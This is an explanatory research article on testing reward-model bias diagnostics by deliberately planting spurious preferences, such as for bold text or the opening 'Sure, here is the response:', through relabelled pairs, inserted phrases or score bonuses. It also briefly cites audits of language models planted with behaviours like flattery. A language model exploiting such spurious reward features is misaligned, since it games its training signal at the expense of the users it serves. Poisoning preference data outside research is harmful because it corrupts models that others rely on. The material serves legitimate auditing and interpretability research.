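# Validating reward model bias diagnostics with planted spurious correlations

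## Why plant a bias in a reward model?

A reward model gives each response to a prompt a numerical score, and a higher score should mean a better response. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training that moves a large language model towards answers people prefer by teaching it to raise the score. If the score also rises for something irrelevant, such as an opening "Certainly!", the language model may learn to include it more often. Several methods are meant to detect preferences for irrelevant features. Experimenters can test these methods by planting a bias, which means deliberately adding such a preference to the reward signal and checking whether each method finds it.

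The usual design, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, is a transformer with a single number as its output, taken at the final token of the response. The training data are pairs. For a prompt $x$, an annotator has compared two responses and preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the two scores into a probability:

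$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Training minimises the average of $-\log P$ over all the pairs, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged. A single score therefore has no absolute meaning, and finding out what a reward model favours requires looking at differences between scores.

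### Length as a spurious correlation

The training loss depends on which response won, not on why. Suppose annotators choose the longer response in 60 per cent of pairs. A model that scores responses only by length, and puts the longer one 0.41 points ahead, has an average loss of 0.673, against 0.693 for a model that scores everything equally. The gain is small, but training will move the model towards rewarding length unless some better feature accounts for the same choices.

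*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) defines a spurious correlation as an attribute-label pair in which the label is more or less probable when the attribute is present than it is overall. Taken literally, this also covers good features such as correctness, since correct answers win more often. Calling a correlation "spurious" adds the judgement that the attribute has nothing to do with the task.

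It is hard to judge how much of a reward model's preference for length is a bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that human raters tend to prefer longer answers and that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight length skew in the preference data. It also cites work in which balancing the data for length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response, which suggests that some of the preference for length was useful.

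The direction of length bias also differs between reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A model with no length bias should pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. An older model based on DeBERTa, a 2021-era language encoder, picked the correct answer at a high rate when it was padded but only at chance when it was concise. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, penalised padding instead.

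### Three families of diagnostic

A diagnostic is any method of estimating which features affect a reward model's score, and by how much. In one family of diagnostics, the investigator changes one feature of a response, tries to leave everything else alone, and averages the change in score over many such counterfactual pairs. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to make the edits, then has it rewrite its own rewrites so that incidental changes, such as corrected typos, cancel out.

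Regression on measured features uses existing responses without editing them. The investigator measures several features of each response in a large set, fits the reward model's score as a weighted sum of these features, and takes each weight as the effect of one feature with the others held fixed. The features might include length in characters, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the query, exclamation marks and bold type, which *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures for a related purpose.

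Both approaches need somebody to name the feature first, which automated discovery tries to avoid. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026), a language model looks at sampled responses with their scores and proposes features in plain words. The pipeline then tests and refines these proposals on counterfactual pairs. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to explain why one response outscored another.

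### No answer key

Each of these diagnostics produces a list of suspected biases, but for an ordinary reward model nobody has the correct list to compare it with. Researchers usually compare it with human opinion or another diagnostic's output instead.

Wang and colleagues count a feature as a bias if the reward model favours it and a judge, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 standing in for human opinion, does not. They carried 17 candidates to a final test on unseen prompts, and 10 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. That is decent evidence that the two models disagree about those ten features. The test doesn't measure how many biases the search missed, and the team concede that it probably missed some, since only 7 of their 20 prompt topics yielded any candidate. The method would also record a mistake by the judge as a bias of the reward model.

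He and colleagues use one diagnostic to check another. They accept an explanation as faithful if adding the named behaviour to the losing response raises its score and removing it from the winning response lowers the score. For one reward model, 48 per cent of their best explainer's explanations passed both tests, compared with 36 per cent for GPT-4o without special training. The other 52 per cent may have failed because the explanation was wrong or because the rewriting model changed something else in the response, and the test cannot distinguish between these causes. The explainer had also learned from examples selected by the same two-way test, so an improvement on that test is less surprising.

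Length bias is an example of this difficulty. Fein and colleagues found significant length effects in all five of the models they tested. Reber and colleagues, who studied other reward models, were more sceptical. They argued that much of what people call length bias may be an artefact of comparing long and short responses that also differ in other ways. They examined a reward model designed to reduce the length bias of an earlier one, and estimated that the improvement was smaller than a plain comparison suggested. The two teams used different models and different edits, so both may be right. But if they had tested the same model and disagreed, they would have had no known true effect to check their results against.

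Inferring the biases from the training data does not work either. In MNLI, a data set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence may follow from the first or contradict it, the word "never" is associated with contradiction at an odds ratio of 2.86, but a model trained on the data may or may not use the word. Ravuru and Srivastava tested this by removing suspect features and checking whether the predictions changed. They confirmed reliance on nine of ten features in BERT, a widely used language encoder, but on only six in its close relative RoBERTa, which was unaffected by contradiction cues that BERT relied on.

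Planting a bias gives experimenters one known entry in the missing list of the reward model's biases. They choose a marker (the feature the bias will favour) and train the model to prefer it, for instance by corrupting some preference labels. They usually also train a control model on the same data without the planted bias. They can then count how often a diagnostic reports the marker and how often it reports features known to have no effect. The reward model still has its natural biases, so a diagnostic that reports something other than the marker isn't necessarily wrong. The control model helps identify these natural biases, because they should appear in both models, while the planted bias should appear only in the model trained to have it.

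### Planted shortcuts in classifiers

The idea of planting a bias comes from earlier research on feature attribution, a group of methods that weight each pixel or word by its part in a classifier's prediction. The resulting highlights often look convincing, but that is little evidence that they are correct.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier to tell birds from dogs after placing every bird on a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The classifier was still 97 per cent accurate when shown only the sky or bamboo with no animal, so it had learned the backgrounds. The team then compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with a mask that put all the weight on the background, using a similarity index that is near 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. On the whole, the methods did highlight the planted feature.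 Thirteen scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08. Against a more lenient mask, which took its weights from the attribution of the background alone, all 15 scored 0.78 or more.

In a study with 54 participants, the maps did not reliably lead people to reject the faulty model. The median rating was 2 or 3 on a five-point scale of willingness to recommend it, depending on the method, and some participants still recommended it. The maps did not appear to help detect a different fault, wrong labels on a tenth of the training images, because they looked much the same whether the model had learned from the right label or the wrong one.

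A model may not use a feature planted in its training data. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) notes that a classifier could reach high accuracy from the original features and ignore an inserted watermark, so it reassigns labels to make the original features less predictive. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues left the real examples largely unchanged and tested after training whether the models used the planted feature. They enlarged three sets of English texts by 20 per cent with synthetic examples in which special tokens, absent from the original texts, determined the label. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In the others, a token mattered only if a second one was present, or the label depended on the order of two tokens. Models trained on the mixture were at least 99.7 per cent accurate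 on a test set where only the shortcut predicted the label, while control models trained on the original data scored 50 per cent, which is chance. The shortcut reduced accuracy on ordinary text by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so a standard test would hardly have revealed it.

Because Bastings and colleagues knew which tokens formed the shortcut, they could measure each attribution method's precision, the share of its top-ranked tokens that belonged to the shortcut. Precision depended heavily on details that users seldom think about. For BERT, scoring each token by the length of its gradient vector gave a precision of 0.99 or better in seven of nine settings, while averaging the vector's components gave about 0.4. Pezeshkpour and colleagues, working at the same time, had reported an accuracy of only 12 to 13 per cent at finding single-token shortcuts, which Bastings and colleagues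 attributed to the averaging. A method that worked for one model or shortcut could also fail for another. With an LSTM, an older type of network, multiplying the gradient by the input gave perfect precision on single-token shortcuts but only 0.35 on one of the two-token shortcuts. With BERT, the same method never exceeded 0.59.

In these tests the experimenter knew what to look for, but the owner of a real model does not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the second situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs, so that the signal was correlated with one class. To test whether a model had learned the signal, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and measured how often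 the prediction switched to the class correlated with the signal. They classified a model as spurious if this rate was above 0.85 and as normal if it was below 0.1.

Comparing the spurious models with normal ones showed that the maps highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it. On dog photographs with a tag, maps from the spurious model matched the tag's position with a similarity of 0.71 to 0.88, while maps from the normal model, which did not use the tag, matched it at 0.73 to 0.81. For the plain gradient method, the normal model's maps were the closer match, at 0.76 against 0.71. Anyone who saw only the spurious model's map would have taken it as evidence that the method could detect reliance on the tag.

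Another method in the study, TCAV, measures how much a prediction depends on concepts that the user supplies. It raised fewer false alarms, and it detected the tag and the stripes when they were among the concepts, but it missed the blur even when blur was included. When the list left out the planted signal, the concept rankings for the spurious model were statistically indistinguishable from those for the normal one. A regression on a fixed list of response features has much the same weakness if the list leaves out the real bias.

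The accompanying study had 200 participants. No method led to a clear rejection of the spurious model among participants who did not know what the planted signal might be. Among those who did know, only TCAV users rejected it.

### What later work has changed

Some of the disappointment has a mathematical basis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for reasonably rich classes of models, the weights some methods assign to features can be an unreliable guide to whether changing a feature would change the output at all. The result applies to methods that are complete (the weights add up to the change in output from some baseline) and linear (the weights for a sum of two models are the sums of their weights). Checking a suspected bias requires knowing whether changing the feature would change the output, so the result is a reason to prefer methods that change the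 feature and measure what happens.

More recent tests also use language models in place of human participants. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) trains one transformer with toxic comments in its data and one without, then has a language model judge which of the two it is looking at from a few internal features. The language model did better when it had more features. *How to train your model organism* (2026) uses an auditing agent to look for biases about race, gender or age planted in language models that answer medical questions. A language model grades each audit from 1 to 5 against a written statement of the true bias. Race was the easiest bias to recover and age the hardest. Extra tools had mixed effects. In a race example, a readout from inside the model raised the score from 3.44 to 4.44. For one model with an age bias, agents that only asked questions scored between 3.00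 and 3.33, while every agent that could also steer the model's internal workings scored 1.00. Without the written statement of the bias to grade against, the steering tool would have seemed to make the agent more capable.

Researchers have only recently used planted correlations to test reward model diagnostics, and so far only on a small scale. Reber and colleagues say that checking their estimator requires known causal effects, and they built test data in which typing errors correlated with an irrelevant feature, whether a film review starts with a vowel. Wang and colleagues added a bonus for each of three markers to an existing reward model's scores to test whether their pipeline would propose the right one. Most of the attribution methods from the classifier studies have no obvious use here. Highlighting can show a planted word but not excessive length, which is a property of the whole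 response.

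## How is a bias planted, and how large is it?

Experimenters can plant a bias in four main ways. They can relabel existing pairs so that the response with the marker wins more often, add pairs in which the preferred response has the marker, or train on data in which the marker and real quality always occur together. They can also leave training unchanged and add a fixed bonus to the score of every response with the marker. Only the bonus has a size that the experimenter knows in advance. In the other cases the reward model has to learn the preference from its data, and it may learn a weaker or stronger preference than intended, or none at all.

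### Relabelling existing pairs

To plant a bias by relabelling, the experimenter takes an ordinary preference data set, finds the pairs in which exactly one response carries the marker, and changes some of the labels so that this response is marked as preferred. The texts stay the same. For example, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) flipped 6.56 per cent of the labels in a set of 15,000 pairs to favour longer responses in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*.

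The Bradley–Terry model shows how large a preference the new labels call for. Take pairs of equal quality in which one response is marked, and set a randomly chosen share $p$ of the labels to favour the marked response. It wins all of these pairs and half of the rest, so its probability of winning is

$$w = p + \frac{1-p}{2} = \frac{1+p}{2}$$

Let $d$ be the score of the marked response minus the score of the other one. The average loss is $-w\log\sigma(d) - (1-w)\log\sigma(-d)$. Its slope is $\sigma(d) - w$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(d) = w$, which gives

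$$d = \log\frac{w}{1-w} = \log\frac{1+p}{1-p}$$

With $p = 0.2$, the marked response wins 60 per cent of the time and the fitted score gap is 0.41. With $p = 0.5$, it wins 75 per cent and the gap is 1.10, and with $p = 0.8$, it wins 90 per cent and the gap is 2.20.

Most real pairs are not of equal quality. Let $q$ be the marked response's lead before relabelling, in log-odds, so that it would have won with probability $\sigma(q)$. Afterwards it wins with probability $p + (1-p)\sigma(q)$, and its log-odds have risen by

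$$\log\frac{1+p\,e^{-q}}{1-p}$$

When $p = 0.5$ and the marked response leads by 2 ($q = 2$), relabelling raises its probability of winning from 0.88 to 0.94, a shift of 0.76 in log-odds. When it trails by 2 ($q = -2$), the probability rises from 0.12 to 0.56, a shift of 2.24. The bonus from relabelling therefore varies with $q$, and it is largest when the marked response is much worse than its rival, because the marked response now wins at least a share $p$ of its comparisons however bad it is.

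The reward model has to fit these unequal shifts together. Suppose that half of the pairs have a quality gap of $+2$ and half a gap of $-2$, and that the model learns one bonus for the marker and one weight for quality. At $p = 0.5$, the labels fit a bonus of 1.50, which is larger than the 1.10 that pairs of equal quality would suggest. The quality gaps also shrink from 2 to 1.26, so the model becomes less sensitive to quality. With a wider range of quality gaps, no single bonus fits exactly, and what the model learns depends on the mix of gaps.

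Changing labels can have side effects even when the changes are random. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly swapped between 0 and 50 per cent of the labels in a widely used preference data set and trained reward models on the results. The average score margin between the chosen and the rejected response halved once 16.3 per cent of the labels were wrong for a small DeBERTa model, and 32.6 per cent for the larger Gemma-2-2B. Accuracy was a poor warning sign, since it fell by only 0.9 percentage points when a tenth of the labels were wrong. The correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 when half were swapped and the labels no longer contained any information about quality. A diagnostic that reports a length bias in a relabelled model may therefore well be right, even if nobody planted one.

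The effect of reversing labels also depends on which pairs are chosen. When Wu reversed 30 per cent of the labels, choosing the pairs with the largest margins left most of the signal in place, while choosing those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it.

This makes realistic relabelling awkward. A person who likes bold text will probably choose the bold answer when two answers are close in quality, but not when the bold one is wrong. Random relabelling doesn't distinguish between these cases. Relabelling only close pairs would be more realistic, but Wu's evidence suggests it might remove more of the quality signal for the same number of changed labels.

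### Adding the marker to preferred responses

Relabelling requires enough existing pairs in which only one response contains the marker. If the marker is rarer, the experimenter has to insert it into existing responses or add new pairs that contain it.

Insertion can produce the constant bonus that relabelling does not. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) puts the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80 per cent of the chosen responses and 20 per cent of the rejected ones. If the insertions are independent, 64 per cent of pairs have the phrase only in the chosen response and 4 per cent only in the rejected one. This ratio of 16 to 1 is the same for close pairs and clear ones, so the bonus that best fits the labels is $\log 16 = 2.77$ in both.

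*RRM* (2024) adds the same phrase to the start of 10 per cent of the chosen responses and none of the rejected ones. Because the phrase never appears in a rejected response, increasing the score bonus for it always lowers the training loss a little further, so no finite bonus is optimal. How large the bonus becomes depends on the learning rate and the length of training.

In the best-documented experiment with added pairs, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024, *From Lists to Emojis*) planted preferences for bold text and for lists. They built their base set from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with several scored responses each. They paired responses whose scores differed by more than 1.0, which gave about 71,600 pairs, and deleted the samples that contained the pattern under test.

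To make the added pairs, they took formatted responses written by several language models, paired each with a copy that had the bold type or the list removed, and labelled the formatted version as preferred. They then trained a reward model from the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B for one epoch on the mixture. To test it, they made 200 pairs per pattern in the same way and counted how often the model scored the formatted version higher. A model with no preference should do so about 50 per cent of the time.

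| Training data | Added pairs (approx.) | Win rate, bold (%) | Win rate, list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base set | 0 | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| + 0.14% bold | 100 | 61.0 | – |
| + 0.35% bold | 250 | 66.0 | – |
| + 0.70% bold | 500 | 88.0 | – |
| + 0.14% list | 100 | – | 71.5 |
| + 0.35% list | 250 | – | 74.0 |
| + 0.70% list | 500 | – | 77.5 |
| + 1.40% list | 1,000 | – | 79.5 |
| + 0.70% bold and 1.40% list | 1,500 | 83.0 | 80.0 |

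The numbers of added pairs are rounded, and they are correct only if the percentages refer to the 71,600. If so, 100 list pairs amount to roughly one pair in every five or six training batches, and they were enough to raise the win rate by 20 points. The next 900 added only 8 more. With bold text, the win rate changed little up to 250 pairs and then jumped by 22 points. An experimenter who wants two biases of equal size therefore can't just add equal numbers of pairs. When Zhang and colleagues planted both biases at once, bold tended to dominate in equal proportions, so they used more list data.

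A win rate measures how often the formatted version scores higher, not by how much. A model that always gives bold text an extra 0.01 points would have a win rate of 100 per cent. With 200 pairs, the rates have a standard error of up to 3.5 points, so the rise from 57.5 to 61.0 could be chance, but the rise to 88.0 is too large to be.

These planted biases were no larger than natural ones. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the base set with its formatted samples kept and none added, the win rates were 89.0 per cent for bold and 92.5 per cent for lists. About 500 added pairs were enough to match the natural preference for bold, but 1,000 were too few to match the one for lists.

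The model acquired the preference in a less realistic way. Annotators rarely compare texts that differ only in their asterisks, and they don't choose the same side every time. The added pairs isolate the marker perfectly, which is probably why so few are needed. Zhang and colleagues also used the same editing procedure to make their training and test pairs, so the win rates may overstate how strongly the model favours naturally occurring formatting.

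Another weakness of inserted phrases is that they can be relevant to the quality of the response. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response with 80 per cent probability and to the rejected one with 20 per cent. But in every prompt, the user has suggested the correct answer and asked for confirmation. The phrase is therefore true, so a reward model that favours it on these prompts is not obviously making a mistake.

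### Training where marker and quality coincide

An experimenter can also plant a bias without any wrong labels, by choosing training data in which the better response is always the marked one. This creates a correlation between the mark and real quality, whereas random relabelling creates an average bias towards the mark. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes earlier work that traces reliance on spurious features to these two sources.

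*RRM* includes a short proof of what goes wrong. In simplified form, let $s$ be the difference in quality between two responses and $a$ the difference in the marker, and let the score gap be $\beta_s s + \beta_a a$. If $a = ks$ in every training pair, the gap equals $(\beta_s + k\beta_a)s$. The labels determine only the sum $\beta_s + k\beta_a$, so models that reward quality, the marker or any mixture of the two have the same loss. Which one training produces depends on the network's starting weights and on which feature is easier to learn.

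The experimenter therefore cannot derive the size of the bias from the planted correlation, or even be sure of its direction. *Beyond Reward Hacking* filtered Yelp, IMDB and Amazon reviews so that every positive review involved a particular concept, such as food or acting, and trained reward models to favour the correct sentiment label. After reinforcement learning against an ordinary reward model, the language model leaned towards "positive" when the concept was present for five of the nine concepts. For the other four it leaned towards "negative", against the correlation in the data. The reinforcement learning may have caused part of this, since the bias was measured in the language model and not in the reward model.

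In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) trained a reward model based on Gemma-2b to score the odd one out in a list of five foods above the other four. In a given training set, those four always came from the same category, such as fruit, so the shortcut "is not a fruit" picked out the same item as the intended rule, "differs from the rest". They made 1,000 training lists for each of five categories (desserts, fruits, sauces, vegetables and snacks) and tested every model on lists dominated by each of the other categories. This gave 20 combinations of training and test category, each with three training seeds.

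Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. On lists of snacks, a model that had learned only "is not a fruit" should be right 15 per cent of the time. In a quarter of these lists the odd one out is a fruit, which the model would rank last. The other lists contain no fruit, so all five items tie and the model has a one-in-five chance of being right.

The models averaged 31.8 per cent. Eight of the 20 combinations scored 25 per cent or below, and models trained on fruits and tested on snacks scored lowest, at 9.1 per cent. Wu and Choudhury think the low scores probably mean the models learned the shortcut, which seems right for those eight. The high scores are harder to interpret. Models trained on vegetables and tested on fruits scored highest, at 70.8 per cent. They may have learned the intended rule, or they may have learned "is not a vegetable" but represent fruits and vegetables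 so similarly that the shortcut rejects both, and so finds the odd item in a list of fruit.

The same ambiguity affects the remedy the experiment was meant to support. Wu and Choudhury's method, DIAL, adds unlabelled lists from the test category and trains the network to represent the two categories alike. It raised average accuracy to 55.9 per cent and improved all 20 combinations. But they acknowledge that a model could align fruits with vegetables and still be rewarding "not fruit". A clearer test would use only the lists of snacks in which a fruit is the odd one out, because the intended rule puts the fruit first in those lists and the shortcut puts it last.

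This design is unrealistic in that the planted feature always coincides with quality. In natural data, a feature such as length goes with quality in some pairs but not in others, and the exceptions provide some training signal for separating the two.

### Adding a bonus to the score

The simplest method doesn't involve training. The experimenter takes an existing reward model $r$ and defines a new score

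$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + b\,m(y)$$

where $m(y)$ is 1 if a program finds the marker in the response and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues used such a bonus to test their discovery pipeline. The original model serves as the control, and the bonus raises the effect of the marker by exactly $b$. It isn't necessarily the whole effect, since the original model may already reward or penalise the marker. If it takes off 0.3 points for an exclamation mark and the bonus is 1.0, a correct diagnostic should report 0.7.

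The drawback of this precision is that the bias sits outside the network, so methods that examine the model's internal workings or its training data can't detect it. The bonus is also the same for every prompt and depends on an exact match. A model trained to favour "Sure, here is the response:" may also score "Certainly!" somewhat higher, or may favour the phrase only before certain kinds of answer, and a diagnostic that detects a uniform bonus may have trouble with a preference like that. A bonus is still a good first test because it has none of relabelling's side effects on quality or length, and a diagnostic that misses it is unlikely to do better with a messier bias.

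### Measuring what the model learned

After training, the experimenter can measure the preference directly. The procedure is to take responses without the marker, insert it by program, score both versions and average the differences. For $n$ responses and an insertion function $M$, the true effect of the marker is

$$\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[r\big(x_i, M(y_i)\big) - r(x_i, y_i)\Big]$$

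Inserting a feature with a program guarantees that nothing else in the text changes, whereas a language model making the edit might change other things. Programmatic insertion works well for an opening phrase and fairly well for bold type. Lists are easier to remove than to insert, and Zhang and colleagues built their test pairs by removal. Neither insertion nor removal works cleanly for length. *Beyond Reward Hacking* points out that it is very hard to make a 50-word counterpart of a 100-word response.

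The same measurement on a control model shows how much of the effect comes from the planting:

$$\Delta = \tau_{\text{planted}} - \tau_{\text{control}}$$

A diagnostic applied to the planted model should recover $\tau_{\text{planted}}$, because that is the preference the model actually has. $\Delta$ shows whether the planting worked.

A control model can favour the marker even if its training data never contained it. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the base set had no samples with the pattern under test, yet the reward model trained on it chose the bold version in 57.5 per cent of pairs. They conclude that deleting the patterned samples does not completely remove the bias. A plausible source is the model they started from, the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, which already uses bold text and lists a great deal in its own answers.

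The evidence for a leftover bias is thin, though. With 200 pairs, a win rate of 57.5 per cent is only about two standard errors above 50. In a later experiment, the same team again deleted every pair with either pattern, and the win rate was 49.0 per cent for bold and 52.5 per cent for lists. The leftover preference for bold may be real or may be variation between runs. Either way, the experimenter has to measure the control model. The model with 0.70 per cent of added bold pairs has a bias of 38 points against a neutral 50 per cent, but 30.5 points against its own control.

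Inserting text can change a reward model's scores even without a planted bias. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) studies how adding short prefixes to the query, such as references to gender or race, shifts a reward model's preferences. After training designed to remove the effect of gender prefixes, a model was close to neutral between prefixes but clearly preferred no prefix. If adding an opening to a response similarly lowers its score, this general penalty could partly hide a planted preference for an opening phrase. Subtracting the control model's effect corrects for this if the penalty is the same in both models.

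For the subtraction to work, the two models should differ only in the planted preference, so they need the same starting weights and the same amount of data. Deleting every pair that contains the marker therefore makes a poor control for a model trained on the full set. When Zhang and colleagues removed both bold text and lists, they lost 57 per cent of their pairs, and accuracy dropped in all four categories of a standard benchmark. If the bias was planted by relabelling, the fairest control is probably a model trained on data with the same share of labels reassigned at random, regardless of the marker. Otherwise the planted model is trained on noisier labels than the control, and judging by Wu's evidence, that alone can shrink its margins and strengthen its preference for length.

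*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* measures the planted preference by inserting the phrase at random before 30 per cent of all test responses, both chosen and rejected. The ordinary reward model averaged 59.2 per cent accuracy on test data from the source it was trained on, 11.4 points below the same kind of model trained without the planted phrase. This difference is hard to interpret because the comparison mixes several changes.

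The drop is too large for the planted preference alone to explain. Exactly one response has the phrase in 42 per cent of the test pairs. If the phrase decided all of these, the model would get half of them right, and if it matched the control's 70.6 per cent on the remaining pairs, its overall accuracy would be about 62 per cent. The actual figure is lower, so the planted model must also have done worse than the control on pairs in which the phrase could make no difference. There are at least two possible reasons: the planted models started from a language model that had learned to write the phrase, and the control may have been tested on data without inserted phrases, since its accuracy matches the one reported for such data. Comparing each model's scores with and without the phrase would have separated the preference from any general loss of accuracy.

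A one-point score difference does not mean the same thing in every reward model. If relabelling has halved the typical margin between good and bad responses, a marker effect of 1.1 points outweighs a quality difference twice as large as before. It is therefore useful to also report the effect as a multiple of the spread of scores among ordinary responses to the same prompt.

The last step is to repeat the training with different random seeds, because the same data can produce models with different preferences. In the food experiment, models trained on desserts and tested on sauces had an average accuracy of 40.0 per cent, with a standard error of 10.7 points over three seeds. For models trained on vegetables and tested on fruits, the standard error was 1.2 points. Averaging over seeds shows how strong a bias a planting method tends to produce, but the experimenter should compare a diagnostic's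 estimate with the true effect in the particular model being tested. If the effect is 0.4 with one seed and 1.6 with another, a diagnostic that gives 1.0 for both matches the average but is off by 0.6 for each model.

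## How is a diagnostic scored against a known bias?

Once the experimenter knows the true effect of each planted bias, scoring a diagnostic is mostly counting. Suppose an experimenter trains 20 reward models with one planted bias each, and picks ten null features per model, which are features known to have no effect on the score. A diagnostic that examines all of them might produce these counts:

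| | Reported | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted biases | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Null features | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Total | 26 | 194 | 220 |

The recovery rate is the share of planted biases that the diagnostic reports, here 16/20 = 0.80. The false-positive rate is the share of null features that it reports, 10/200 = 0.05. The false discovery rate is the share of reports that are false, 10/26 = 0.38. It is much higher than the false-positive rate because there are ten times as many null features as planted biases. With 2,000 null features and the same recovery and false-positive rates, 100 of 116 reports would be false. False discovery rates are therefore comparable only between diagnostics tested on the same mix of features.

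If a diagnostic also estimates the size of each bias, its error is the estimate minus the true effect. The mean error shows whether the diagnostic tends to overstate or understate effects, and the mean absolute error shows how far off its estimates typically are.

These averages should include the biases that the diagnostic missed. Suppose that every planted bias has a true effect of 1.0, that the estimates have a standard error of 0.40, and that the diagnostic reports a feature when its estimate is above 0.66 (a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level). On average, this produces the counts in the table. The estimates average 1.14 for the 16 recovered biases and 0.44 for the four missed ones, so leaving out the missed ones makes an unbiased method appear to overstate effects by 14 per cent. The estimates for the ten false reports average 0.83, so a reader could not easily pick them out by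 size.

### Choosing null features

Without null features, a diagnostic could get a perfect score by reporting everything. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, in 56 language models and had an agent investigate each model. The agent made ten guesses per run, and the run succeeded if a language model judged that at least one guess captured the planted behaviour, even if the other nine were wrong. Someone who knew the list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random and succeed 71 per cent of the time, while the agent with the best tool succeeded in 58.0 per cent of runs. The agent did not have the list, and it made ten guesses whichever tool it used, so the comparison between tools is still informative. But the success rate doesn't measure how reliable any single guess is.

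To confirm that a feature is null, the experimenter can insert it with a program and check that the average change in score is within a pre-chosen tolerance of zero. For a regression, a tag assigned to responses by coin toss is an even safer choice, because it isn't in the text and so cannot affect the score.

Null features should be about as common as the marker. Suppose a diagnostic is run on 1,000 responses whose scores have a standard deviation of 1, and it reports a feature if the average score with the feature is more than 0.2 higher than without it. It would report a null feature present in 30 per cent of responses about 0.2 per cent of the time, but one present in 1 per cent of responses 26 per cent of the time, because only ten responses contain it. Rare null features have the opposite effect when the diagnostic is a language model that reads a few sampled responses and proposes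 features. The model will hardly ever propose a feature it hasn't seen, so its false-positive rate will look lower than it is.

Some null features should also be correlated with the marker. Suppose the marker adds 1.0 points and appears in 30 per cent of responses. Exclamation marks add nothing, but they appear in 70 per cent of the marked responses and 20 per cent of the others. Then 60 per cent of the responses with an exclamation mark also have the marker, compared with 14 per cent of those without one. Comparing the average rewards of these two groups would wrongly suggest that exclamation marks add 0.46 points. A test using only null features unrelated to the marker would not detect this error.

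For diagnostics that edit responses, the null edits should be as large as the real ones. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) originally used null edits that were too small in its tests of image classifiers. In its procedure, language models describe features that a classifier may be using as shortcuts, such as the background. The procedure then edits each feature and confirms it as a shortcut if the edit changes the classifier's confidence more than null edits do. The original null edits were a slight brightness change and a slight blur, which alter an image far less than a new background does.

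Alavi later added placebo edits, such as replacing a background with another of the same type. With the original null edits, the procedure wrongly confirmed 14 of 64 placebos (22 per cent) as shortcuts. When the null edits included placebos, it confirmed none of 64. All 34 distinct edits that had passed in the first round still passed, so the weak null edits had not changed those findings. Alavi acknowledges choosing the placebo after seeing the results. For a reward model, a suitable null edit for a planted header might be another inserted line of similar length in the same place.

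### Reports that nobody planned

A diagnostic may report a feature that is neither the marker nor one of the null features. Counting such a report as false assumes that the planted bias is the model's only bias.

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, made this assumption true by design. They studied methods for finding blindspots, which are describable groups of images on which a classifier does much worse than usual. Calculating a false discovery rate requires the complete list of blindspots, they point out, so they generated images of simple shapes that varied in only six to eight features and mislabelled the training images in one to three chosen groups. The resulting classifiers were about 99 per cent accurate outside these groups and almost always wrong inside them, so they had no other blindspots.

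Nobody can list every feature of a text in this way, and ordinary reward models have unplanned biases. Wang and colleagues found that the reward model Skywork-V2-8B favoured bold type on a broad mix of prompts and lists on requests for how-to guides. If an experimenter added a bonus for headers to this model, a diagnostic would still be right to report a bias towards bold type. Such a bias may come from the base model. Fein and colleagues included three reward models with the same training pipeline but different base models to see how biases vary with the base.

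A direct test can settle whether an unplanned report is true. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) runs one for the keyword "AI", using pairs of responses with similar content, one with the keyword and one without. A standard reward model trained on preference data biased towards the keyword gave the "AI" responses an average score of 5.84, against 5.23 for the others, and preferred them in 76.9 per cent of pairs. Across all the models trained on the biased data, the rate ranged from 62.6 to 96.8 per cent. Four outside reward models preferred the "AI" response in only 12.9 to 30.3 per cent of pairs.

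The outside models are weaker evidence than a control model because they also differ in training data. Running the direct test on a control model would show whether an unplanned bias is natural or a side effect of the planting, but a diagnostic is correct to report the bias in either case.

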